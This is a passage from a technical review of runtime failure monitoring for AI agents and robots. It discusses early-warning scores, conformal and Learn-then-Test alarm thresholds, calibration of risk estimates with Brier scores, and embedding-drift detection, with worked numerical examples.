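- the surprisal of the agent's or user's words, which is the average of −log p over the informative words, where p is the probability the model gave each word;
- how much the agent's message repeats a recent one, both in meaning and in wording;
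- how far a tool's result differs in meaning from the agent's request;
- how far the customer's reply differs in meaning from the agent's message.

The repetition score multiplies the similarity in meaning by the overlap in wording. An agent listing different flights repeats the meaning but changes many of the words, so it scores lower than an agent stuck on one sentence. The final score for a run combines its worst step with the average of its few worst steps, because a plain average would mostly hide a single bad step. If 19 steps have a risk of 0.2 and one has a risk of 0.9, the plain average is only 0.235.

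Over complete runs, TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across three models and three kinds of customer (airline, shop and phone company), and it beat the other uncertainty scores in all nine cases. To test early warning, Tayebati and colleagues fixed a threshold for each score and recorded when failed runs first crossed it. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the TRACER score crossed its threshold within the first 20% of the run in 68% of failed airline runs and 97% of failed shop and phone-company runs.

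These percentages cover only failed runs and leave out the false-positive rate, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every run would score 100%. On the shop runs, TRACER's AUROC was 0.673. At that level, any threshold that catches 97.3% of failures must flag at least 31% of successes, and would flag about 90% if the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width. Both figures assume that the early-warning threshold applies to a score that ranks runs about as well as TRACER's final one.

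*Last Step Matters* compares failed and successful runs at the same relative point. Li and colleagues gave five language models difficult research questions and let them search the web. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers also computed four scores from the probabilities of the generated words. Halfway through the run, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the models' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Using a trained classifier to combine the scores did not improve early prediction.

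Their explanation is that the agents often abandon one line of search and start another, so confidence before a switch refers to a search that the agent later drops. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of runs contained such a switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and a correct final answer stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation, but the correlation could also be higher because steps after the last switch tend to be closer to the end of the run, when the agent has found more evidence.

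A third study, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), helps separate the effect of the signals from that of the measurements. It predicts the failure of web agents from their visible behaviour, using counts of repeated actions, loops and errors. It also asks the agent several times what it intends to do and measures how consistent the answers are.

| Study | Task | Signals | Early-warning measure | Result |
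|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebati and colleagues | Customer service | Surprisal, repetition, mismatched replies and tool results | Share of failed runs flagged in the first 20% | 68% to 97% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Li and colleagues | Web research | Stated confidence, word probabilities | AUROC halfway through | At most 0.60 on average |
| Pan and colleagues | Web navigation | Repetition, errors, consistency of answers | AUROC over partial runs | 0.65 to 0.85 |

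In Pan and colleagues' tests, stated confidence averaged over the steps so far had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.69, while visible behaviour and consistency together reached 0.65 to 0.85. This supports both the negative result for early confidence and TRACER's use of repetition and mismatches. However, the higher figures are partly due to an easier task. Pan and colleagues labelled a partial run as failing only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected, so their monitor can score well by recognising mistakes that have already happened. *Last Step Matters* tests predictions of the final outcome, including those made before the agent has made a mistake.

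The type of task matters too. Searching the web doesn't change anything, so an agent can easily abandon a bad line of search. An agent on a command line may delete a file or break a program and have to continue from there. When Li and colleagues tested three models on command-line tasks, the confidence the models stated halfway through predicted the outcome with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. The agents also switched direction less often. Customer-service agents change bookings and accounts, so TRACER's tasks may resemble command-line tasks more than web research in this respect.

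The evidence therefore doesn't show a direct conflict. *Last Step Matters* makes a good case against relying on early confidence in web research. TRACER ranks complete customer-service runs better than the scores it was compared with, but its early-warning figures can't show whether it separates failures from successes early. Reporting the false-positive rate at the same threshold, or the AUROC after 20% of each run, would settle this.

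Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using confidence. One method pauses the agent and makes it reconsider whenever its confidence falls below 80. The other lets it finish, then restarts the task if the final confidence is below 90, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models and on all three sets of questions. Restarting suits research questions because a second search does no harm, but an agent that has cancelled a customer's flight can't simply start again.

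### Predicting the result of the next action

Robot monitors can also look ahead by predicting the effect of the next movement. This requires a world model, a network that uses the current camera images and a proposed action to forecast how the scene will change.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a failure detector on such forecasts. The robot's controller proposes a short sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the latent representation that would follow. A second network takes all the predictions made so far in the run and produces a failure score. This network is trained on the final outcome of each run, without labels for when a failure began. The detector uses only images and proposed movements, so it does not need access to the controller's internal states.

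The proposed action helps interpret an ambiguous image. A cup on a table is normal before the robot reaches for it, a sign of trouble after the robot tries to lift it, and the correct result after the robot puts it down. The history helps for the same reason. On real robots, a version of the detector that judged each step separately performed close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.59. The full version had the highest AUROC in three of four settings, with scores between 0.87 and 0.93.

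Foresight was most useful on long tasks. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household work in which successful runs last 8,557 steps on average, its AUROC was 0.76 and its balanced accuracy was 78%. The best scores among the other methods were 0.72 and 64%. Zhang and colleagues chose the alarm setting with the best balanced accuracy for each method, so these accuracies are somewhat optimistic. They calculated AUROC from the highest score in each whole run, so it does not measure how early the forecasts warn of failure.

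ReAP, the robot monitor described at the start, scores the risk after the proposed action separately from the present risk, so an action that would lead to high risk can be rejected before the robot carries it out.

Both methods predict only a short way ahead at each step. A Markov chain can combine many short steps into a long forecast because it has few states and fixed probabilities. A world model would have to feed its own predictions back in, so small errors would accumulate. It also can't predict what it has not learned, such as how slippery a new kind of glass is.

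### Critical slowing down

The methods so far need records of earlier runs, and most need some of those runs to have failed. Ecologists and climate researchers have studied a possible warning sign, called critical slowing down, that can be detected from a system's recent history alone. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, where they suddenly change to a different state.

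A simple model shows what it does to the data. Let xₜ be the system's distance from its normal level at time t, and let εₜ be a random disturbance with variance σ²:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + εₜ.

If a is between 0 and 1, the system keeps a fraction a of its deviation at each step and recovers from the rest. The variance of x is σ²/(1 − a²). The lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the next, equals a. Both rise as a approaches 1 and the system loses its ability to recover:

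| a | Share of a disturbance left after 10 steps | Variance, if σ² = 1 | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 | 0.99 |

A monitor would compute variance and autocorrelation over a moving window and check for a rise in both. Variance alone can mislead because it also rises when the disturbances get larger.

The warning works only if the system has a normal level to which it returns and loses stability gradually, more slowly than it recovers from disturbances. The monitor must also measure a quantity involved in the change. A large shock can push a system past a tipping point while it is still recovering quickly, without either statistic rising first. A rise also doesn't always mean that a tipping point is near, since a slow trend in the inputs can make neighbouring values more alike.

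Many machine learning failures don't fit these assumptions. A faulty software update can change a model's behaviour abruptly. An agent working through a task moves from one stage to the next and has no fixed level to return to. If it gets stuck in a loop, its actions become more alike and their autocorrelation may rise, but only after the loop has started.

Single runs are also short. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation a over n steps is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). With a = 0.5 and 30 steps, this is 0.16, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A service that records its error rate or response quality every minute for months would be a better candidate, if it declines gradually.

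No published study appears to have shown critical slowing down before the failure of a deployed machine learning system. The closest evidence among the agent studies suggests that failures occur without it, but this evidence is weak. Cho and colleagues classed 97% of 1,329 failed SWE-agent runs as sudden, with no gradual decline. However, they measured how well each run followed the known transitions, which hardly varies even in failed runs, and they did not test for rising variance or autocorrelation in this analysis. A proper test would take long records from a system that got worse slowly and check whether variance and autocorrelation both rose more often before failures than during equally long periods without one.

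## Setting the alarm threshold and checking its calibration

A score raises no alarms until someone chooses a threshold, and an operator can't act sensibly on an alarm without knowing how often such alarms are right. Papers on monitoring describe a monitor as "calibrated" when it has any of these properties:

- The false-positive rate is what the builder promised. With a threshold set for 5%, no more than 5% of successful runs raise an alarm.
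- Stated probabilities come true. Of all the runs given a 30% risk of failure, 30% fail.
- The positive predictive value is known, so the operator knows how likely a run with an alarm is to fail.

A monitor can have a controlled false alarm rate or accurate probabilities and still be unable to distinguish runs that will fail from runs that won't. A builder can set a threshold for 5% false alarms even if the score is a random number, but the monitor will then flag only 5% of the failed runs. A monitor that assigns a 1% risk to every run of a system that fails 1% of the time has accurate probabilities, but they don't show which runs are more likely to fail.

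### A threshold from the highest scores of successful runs

With a constant threshold, a run raises an alarm if its highest score crosses the threshold, so the builder needs only the highest score from each run. Setting the false-alarm rate per step would not work. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs would raise at least one.

Split conformal prediction turns the highest scores into a threshold:

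1. Set aside n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Record the highest score of each.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted false-positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new run's score exceeds the threshold.

The method assumes that a new successful run is exchangeable with the n calibration runs, meaning that shuffling all n + 1 would not change their joint distribution. If there are no ties, the new run's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Only n + 1 − k of these places lie above the threshold, so

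P(alarm | success) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score to use, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A false-alarm rate of 5% needs at least 19 successful runs, and a rate of 1% needs at least 99. With 19 runs, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and a new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 successful runs for their real robot, so they could not set a rate below about 7%.

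The table of ten runs near the start contained six successes. With six successful runs, the lowest false-positive rate a conformal threshold can guarantee is 1/7, or 14%. That guarantee requires a threshold of 0.85, which only one of the four failed runs exceeds. The threshold of 0.60 used there had a measured false-positive rate of 17%. The nearest conformal threshold, 0.55, flags the same runs but guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 2/7, or 29%.

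The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. With 20 successes and α = 5%, the plain 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, and a new success exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected rule uses the 20th smallest score, which lowers the probability to 4.8%. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) use the uncorrected version in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, a robot failure detector, and therefore treat their rate as approximate. With a nominal rate of 5%, their detector flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps. These per-step rates don't show whether the nominal rate held for whole runs, because a single flagged step makes a run a false alarm.

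### A guarantee for one particular threshold

The 5% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. With 19 runs, the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% whenever all 19 scores fall within the lowest 95% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10% is 14%.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, set thresholds for language-model agents that hold with a stated confidence. They choose the smallest k for which

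P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ,

where Bin is a binomial count and δ is the accepted risk that the threshold is too low. This requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, or 45 for a 5% rate with 90% confidence. More data reduces the cost of the extra certainty but doesn't remove it. With 200 successful runs, the average guarantee allows nine of them to score above the threshold, and the 90% guarantee allows only five. The higher threshold will also miss more failures.

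This method works with any score. The one that Sadhuka and colleagues recommend is a ratio, which compares how likely the agent's scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. They estimate it with a classifier:

ratio = (1 − g)/g × s/(1 − s),

where g is the classifier's probability of success and s is the share of runs that succeed. If 80% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 30% chance, the ratio is 0.7/0.3 × 0.8/0.2, or 9.3. With exact ratios, an alarm at 1/α, here 20, would keep false alarms at or below 5% without any calibration runs. The classifier's ratios are only estimates, so the method still sets the threshold from calibration data. The paper reports better control of false alarms and more detected failures than other methods on six datasets. On one dataset, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy for 80% of the tokens,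 so the saving had a noticeable price.

### A threshold that changes during the run

To avoid frequent false alarms, a constant threshold has to be high enough for the stage of the task in which successful runs score highest. Suppose successful runs average 0.1 while a robot reaches for an object, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.5 while it grips, with a spread of 0.1. A constant threshold of 0.7 avoids most false alarms during gripping, but it misses a run that scores 0.4 during reaching, which is far outside the normal range for that stage.

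A time-varying band follows the normal scores:

hₜ = μₜ + c wₜ,

where μₜ is the mean score of successful runs at step t, wₜ is their spread, and c is a constant. With c = 2, the threshold in the example is 0.2 during reaching and 0.7 during gripping, so the band catches the abnormal reach.

To choose c, the builder computes the largest value of (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ in each successful run and takes the conformal quantile of these values. This is the highest-score method applied to a rescaled score, and the rescaling needs separate runs. Römer and colleagues, whose scores were often lowest at the start of a run, fit the mean and the width of the band on separate halves of their successful runs. A 5% rate then requires 19 runs just to choose c.

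The band works best when every run is at about the same stage of the task at step 40. A quick robot may start to grip while the threshold is still at 0.2 and set off a false alarm. If the calibration runs include many quick ones, c has to grow to cover them, which raises the threshold at every step. This may explain why the band did worse than a constant threshold when Podolinsky and colleagues tried both on VLA-TuG. Their experiment covered many different tasks, whose stages probably came at different steps. With a target of 20% false alarms on familiar tasks, the two had similar false-positive rates, 18.0% and 19.2%, but the band caught 54% of failures by their onset and the constant threshold caught 73%.

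Combining two scores also affects the guarantee. FIPER, Römer and colleagues' monitor, raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their bands. If each score has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the combination does too. A rule that raises an alarm when either score is high, such as the distance limit suggested earlier as an addition to a contrast score, could reach 10%. Setting each threshold for 2.5% would keep the combined rate at or below 5%, but this takes at least 39 successful runs.

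### Limiting false alarms and late detections together

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every guarantee described so far. To rule this out, Podolinsky and colleagues use Learn-then-Test, a procedure that looks for thresholds with both a false-positive rate of at most α and an early true-positive rate of at least β. The procedure needs successful runs as well as failed runs in which the onset of failure is marked.

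For each candidate threshold, the procedure starts by assuming that the threshold misses at least one target, and accepts it only if the calibration data make that very unlikely. Here is how they applied it:

1. They listed 181 candidate thresholds from low to high.
2. For each threshold, they computed two p-values. One is the probability of seeing so few false alarms if the true rate were α, and the other is the probability of seeing so few late or missed detections if the true early detection rate were β. The larger of the two counts.
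3. They started at 40 places in the list and moved up from each, accepting thresholds until one had a p-value above 0.0025. Since 40 × 0.0025 = 0.1, there is at most a 10% chance of accepting any threshold that misses a target.
4. From the accepted thresholds, they chose the one with the highest early detection rate. If there were none, the procedure abstained, which means it returned no threshold.

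These tests are strict. Suppose there are 80 successful and 100 failed calibration runs, roughly the numbers in the experiment, and both targets are 15%. A threshold passes only if it flags at most 3 of the 80 successes and catches at least 27 of the 100 failures by their onset. The builder must therefore observe a false-positive rate below 4% to guarantee that the true rate is at most 15%.

Podolinsky and colleagues repeated training, calibration and testing 14 times on LIBERO-X, using the held-out tasks, combinations and skills described earlier. For each false-alarm target, they used the highest early detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the repetitions. The last three columns show how often each method met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks.

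| False-alarm target | Early detection target | Repetitions certified | Learn-then-Test | Highest-score method | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

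On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified repetition. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified repetitions, compared with at most 21% for the highest-score method at the same targets. Learn-then-Test abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions at targets from 15% to 50%, and in all 14 at a target of 10%.

The comparison favours Learn-then-Test because its percentages leave out the repetitions in which it abstained, which may have been the hardest, and because it set much higher thresholds. With a target false-positive rate of 20%, it had a rate of 15.5% on unseen tasks and caught 37.0% of failures in time. The highest-score method had almost the same results with a target of 10%: a false-positive rate of 15.6%, with 35.3% of failures caught in time. Much of the advantage in the table therefore comes from a safety margin, which a builder could also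 get by giving the simpler method a stricter target.

On familiar tasks, the highest-score method met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of repetitions. Podolinsky and colleagues warn that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But this method guarantees only the average false-positive rate, which was close to the target, at 14.2% for a target of 15%. An operator who will deploy one monitor with one threshold has good reason to want the stronger guarantee.

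Unlike a margin alone, Learn-then-Test provides a certified rate of early detection and a clear indication when the data can't support the targets. Its results on unseen tasks are only a rough guide, because no guarantee covers those tasks and the 14 repetitions used only ten different sets of them.

### What an alarm is worth

*SAFE* describes an alarm from its band as declaring a failure with "nominal confidence 1 − α". Here α refers to successful runs, so α = 5% doesn't mean that a run with an alarm has a 95% chance of failing. Finding that chance takes Bayes' rule, as in the ten-run example.

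Take a monitor that catches 70% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes, and follow it through 1,000 runs:

| Share of runs that fail | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 70/160 = 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 7 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7/106 = 6.6% |

If one run in 100 fails, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.7% for half of the alarms to be correct, assuming the detector still catches 70% of failures. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 141 successful runs. A stricter threshold would normally catch fewer failures, so the number of runs needed is actually higher.

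Because Learn-then-Test limits both error rates, it also gives a lower bound on the predictive value:

PPV ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α),

where π is the share of runs that fail. Podolinsky and colleagues report bounds of 58% to 71%. These held in every certified repetition on familiar tasks and in 70% to 100% of them on unseen tasks.

The bounds on predictive value look reassuring mainly because about 58% of the simulated runs failed. When α and β are both 15%, they cancel and the bound equals the failure rate, π. The 58% guaranteed for that pair is therefore no better than flagging runs at random. The actual predictive value on familiar tasks was 92%, so the bound can be quite loose. The best bound, 71%, came from α = 20% and β = 35%. On a system that fails in 1% of its runs, the same pair would guarantee only 1.7%.

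### Checking stated probabilities

A monitor that estimates the risk of failure at every step gives the operator more information than an alarm. It may be worth asking a person to check the run when the risk is 30% and stopping the run when it is 90%, but only if the percentages are accurate.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If r(p) is the share of runs that actually fail among those given risk p, the score splits into two parts:

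mean (p − y)² = mean (p − r(p))² + mean r(p)(1 − r(p)).

The term with p − r(p) is the calibration error. The other measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the stated risk is known. Suppose half of a robot's runs are easy and fail 10% of the time, and the other half are hard and fail 70% of the time:

| Stated risk, easy and hard runs | Calibration error | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
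|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10% and 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Calibration error alone would not distinguish the monitor that always outputs 40% from the one that outputs 10% or 70%. AUROC would not distinguish outputs of 10% and 70% from outputs of 0% and 100%, because both rank the runs the same way.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applies the Brier score at each step of a robot's run. It shows that the prediction with the lowest expected score is the probability of the final outcome given everything that has happened so far. When success is the only reward, this probability is the value function from reinforcement learning, so the usual methods for training value functions can also calibrate a monitor.

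The simplest method trains the prediction at every step directly on the final outcome. Temporal-difference training instead pulls each prediction towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome:

loss = Σ (fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² + (f_T − y)²,

where the sum runs over all steps before the last step T. A slightly older copy of the network supplies fₜ₊₁ to keep training stable.

Temporal-difference training can help when few recorded runs pass through a given state. Suppose five runs approached a glass from the left and all succeeded. They then reached the same grip as 300 other runs, 40% of which failed. Training on outcomes would push the estimated risk of the left approach towards zero because of five lucky runs, whereas temporal-difference training would push it towards 40%, the risk estimated for the grip.

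Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained *SAFE*'s recurrent probe both ways. The table shows results on tasks held out of training, averaged over 21 random splits. A lower Brier score is better.

| Controller and tasks | Brier, trained on outcomes | Brier, temporal difference | AUROC, trained on outcomes | AUROC, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
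| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The Brier score improved in five of the six settings, but AUROC improved in only three. With UniVLA, the probabilities became much more accurate while the ranking got slightly worse. On the Franka arm, half of the runs for each task failed, so always predicting a 50% chance of failure would give a Brier score of 0.25, and the probe trained on outcomes did worse than that.

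The method also produced good probabilities without access to the controller's internal features. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, the controller's average confidence in its own actions had a Brier score of 0.364 on unseen tasks. A recurrent network trained on the same action probabilities with temporal differences scored 0.197, the best result in that setting. Raw confidence can mislead because the controller may be unsure about actions that don't matter, such as whether to open or close an empty gripper while the robot is moving.

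### Scoring the whole sequence of predictions

Some evaluations reduce a monitor's sequence of probabilities for a run to a single number. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last, the average or the lowest confidence in a language-model agent's run. Suppose a run eventually fails, and the monitor estimated the risk of failure at its four steps as 20%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The last prediction has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but the monitor badly underestimated the risk at the early steps, when a warning would have been most useful.

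Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score, which scores every step and adds up the results with fixed weights:

TPS = Σ wₜ S(pₜ, y).

S can be the Brier score or another strictly proper score, meaning its expected value is best only when the stated probability is the true one. The total is then strictly proper for the whole sequence. By default, early steps count more, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for a run of four steps. With the Brier score, the run above gets 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.42. The paper reports that in tests on four sets of agent tasks, adjusting the probabilities could change this score substantially while leaving ranking measures almost unchanged.

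Some runs reach a limit on steps or cost before anyone knows their outcome. Leaving them out can distort the result, because long runs may fail more often. Raghu and colleagues instead score such a run as a mixture of success and failure, weighted by the estimated probability of each when it stopped. Without an estimate, they count the run as a failure, which is pessimistic.

Both versions assume that the reason a run stopped gives no further information about its outcome. This can hold when runs stop at a fixed step limit, but it does not hold when a monitor stops runs because they look likely to fail. A team should therefore check the monitor's probabilities on runs where it records its predictions but nobody acts on them.

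### When the guarantees stop holding

Every guarantee in this section assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Steps within a run are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. Ward and colleagues point out that summarizing each run with one number avoids this problem, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

Runs of the same task also resemble one another, so a run of a new task isn't like one more draw from the calibration runs. Suppose a team calibrates on 200 successful runs of four tasks and then gives the robot a fifth task. To apply the ranking argument to new tasks, the team would have to draw one run from each task, and with four tasks the lowest rate it could guarantee is 1/5, or 20%. Guaranteeing a 5% rate on new tasks takes at least 19 calibration tasks, however many runs the team has of each.

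A threshold may no longer have the error rate it was set for, because conditions also change after deployment. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment and in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as possible causes. On the unseen tasks in LIBERO-X, for example, the highest-score method was aimed at 20% false alarms but produced 37%.

Updating the monitored model can break the guarantee even if the update improves the model. A new version may represent the same situations with different vectors, so a score of 0.8 may no longer mean the same thing. The computation for recalibrating took Podolinsky and colleagues less than two milliseconds. Most of the effort goes into collecting new runs with known outcomes. Their calibration sets contained 158 to 209 labelled runs, although a simple 5% threshold needs only 19 successful runs from the new version.

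Recalibrating the threshold on ordinary service records can raise the false alarm rate if alarms stop runs. Suppose the threshold flags 10% of would-be successes, and the operator stops every flagged run. The records then contain only successes that scored below the threshold. A new threshold set to flag 10% of these will flag 19% of all would-be successes, and after four such recalibrations the threshold will flag 41%. The operator can prevent this by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue where that is safe, and giving them extra weight in the calibration to represent the runs that were stopped.

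A team should recalibrate after any change to the model, the monitor, the sensors or the range of tasks. Between changes, it can track the share of runs that raise an alarm, which requires no labels. If 1% of runs fail, the monitor catches 70% of them, and the false-positive rate is 5%, about 11 of every 200 runs should raise an alarm. If 25 do, either the threshold has stopped working or the system is failing more often, and the team has to label some of those runs to find out which. The team can run this check continuously with sequential tests.

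If the share of failures has changed and both error rates have not, the threshold can stay where it is, but the predictive value needs recalculating. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest keeping a moving average of the failure rate for this purpose.

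## Detecting drift in the traffic as a whole

Besides the share of runs that raise an alarm, a team can track which kinds of input arrive, because the system fails far more often on some kinds than on others. The team needs labels once, to estimate how often the system fails on each kind. After that, the team only has to count the inputs of each kind.

### Weighting each region by its failure rate

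The count works like this:

1. Cluster the embeddings of a sample of ordinary traffic into regions, for example with k-means, and keep the cluster centres fixed.
2. Use labelled records to estimate the failure rate rⱼ in each region.
3. Assign every new input to the region with the nearest centre, and compute each region's share wⱼ of the day's traffic.
4. Add up the products: expected failure rate = Σ wⱼ rⱼ.

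Here is an invented system with three regions:

| | Region A (1% fail) | Region B (5% fail) | Region C (40% fail) | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Monday | 87% | 8% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Tuesday | 87% | 11% | 2% | 2.2% |

On both days, 3% of the traffic moved out of region A. On Monday it went to region C, where an input is 39 percentage points more likely to fail than in region A, and expected failures rose by more than half. On Tuesday it went to region B, and expected failures barely changed. A detector that measures only how much traffic has moved would give both days the same score.

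The input counts are usually more reliable than the failure rates. With 1,000 inputs a day, region C's share of 2% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise to 5% is easy to recognise. But if the 40% failure rate came from only 20 labelled inputs, its standard error is 11 points, which makes Monday's estimate uncertain by about half a point.

The method assumes that the failure rate within each region stays the same. If region A's rate rose from 1% to 2%, the true failure rate on a day with the usual shares would be 3.0%, but the estimate would remain at 2.1%. Concept drift can change a region's failure rate, and so can inputs that move towards harder cases without leaving the region. Smaller regions reduce the second problem but leave fewer labels for each. Inputs far from every centre need their own category, because otherwise a new kind of input is given the failure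 rate of the closest region.

### Comparing embeddings with a reference distribution

A distribution test needs neither regions nor failure rates. It compares a window of recent embeddings with reference embeddings and raises an alarm if they differ more than two samples from the same source usually would. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it handles one coordinate at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles whole vectors. With k(x, y) for the similarity of two embeddings, it is

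MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y),

where x and x′ are reference embeddings and y and y′ are recent ones. It is zero if embeddings are as similar across the two groups as within them. A third approach trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from old ones. If its accuracy on held-out inputs is above chance, the two groups differ.

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, present a faster test called DriftLens. It takes the embeddings that a classifier already computes, shortens them with PCA and fits one Gaussian to the reference data and another to each new window. The Fréchet distance between the two is

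‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_b Σ_w)),

where b stands for the reference data, w for the window, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single coordinate, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the mean moves from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

DriftLens also computes a distance for each predicted class. To set a threshold, it draws 10,000 random windows from drift-free held-out data, discards the largest 1% of their distances and uses the largest remaining one. About 1% of normal windows should exceed any one threshold if normal traffic resembles the held-out data.

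The evaluation covered 17 cases with text, image and speech classifiers. In most of them, Greco and colleagues left a class out of training and then mixed it into the stream. For example, they added photographs of the sea for a classifier trained only on glaciers, mountains, forests, buildings and streets. Other cases used blurred images, or biographies of male nurses for a classifier whose training data included female nurses but no male ones. Between 5% and 20% of the inputs in a drifted window came from the changed data, except in the blurring case, where 5% to 20% of each image's pixels were blurred.

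The paper's main score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of normal windows without an alarm and the share of drifted windows with one, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0. DriftLens averaged 0.82 on the larger datasets and 0.92 on the smaller ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for the best of four other tests. It came first in 15 of the 17 cases and took at most 0.2 seconds per window. The distance it computes also rose and fell with the amount of drift (rank correlation of at least 0.85), so plotting it can show whether drift is getting worse.

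These results probably overstate how well the method works. All the drift was simulated, and the windows contained nearly equal numbers of each class. In deployment, the mix of classes varies from day to day, which is enough to change the overall distance. Greco and colleagues also gave two of the competing tests smaller reference samples to limit running time. In most of the tests, the drift was a class that the classifier had never learned, so every drifted input was necessarily misclassified. In ordinary traffic, drift does not always cause errors.

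The distances for single classes help a person investigate an alarm. When photographs of the sea arrived, the distances rose most for inputs classified as glaciers and mountains, and hardly at all for forests. DriftLens then clustered the inputs classified as glaciers and displayed those nearest the centre of each cluster. One cluster showed glaciers and the other showed the sea. A team that tracks the share of inputs in each region could compute the same distance within each region, since a region's failure rate may change when its inputs do.

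### Why a daily test raises too many false alarms

Suppose a team runs a drift test every day with a false-positive rate of 5%, and the traffic never changes. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% after 30 days, and the team should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the daily rate to 0.014% would keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%. But such a strict test misses moderate drift, and because it judges each day alone, it doesn't combine weak evidence from 20 days in a row.

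A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence from one input to the next, and the team can check it as often as it likes. It starts from a score for each input, such as a novelty score or the entropy of a classifier's output, and ranks each new score in a pool of n earlier ones. If there are no ties, the conformal p-value is

p = (number of higher scores in the pool + u) / (n + 1),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If 2 of 99 earlier scores are higher than the new one, p lies between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the inputs are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

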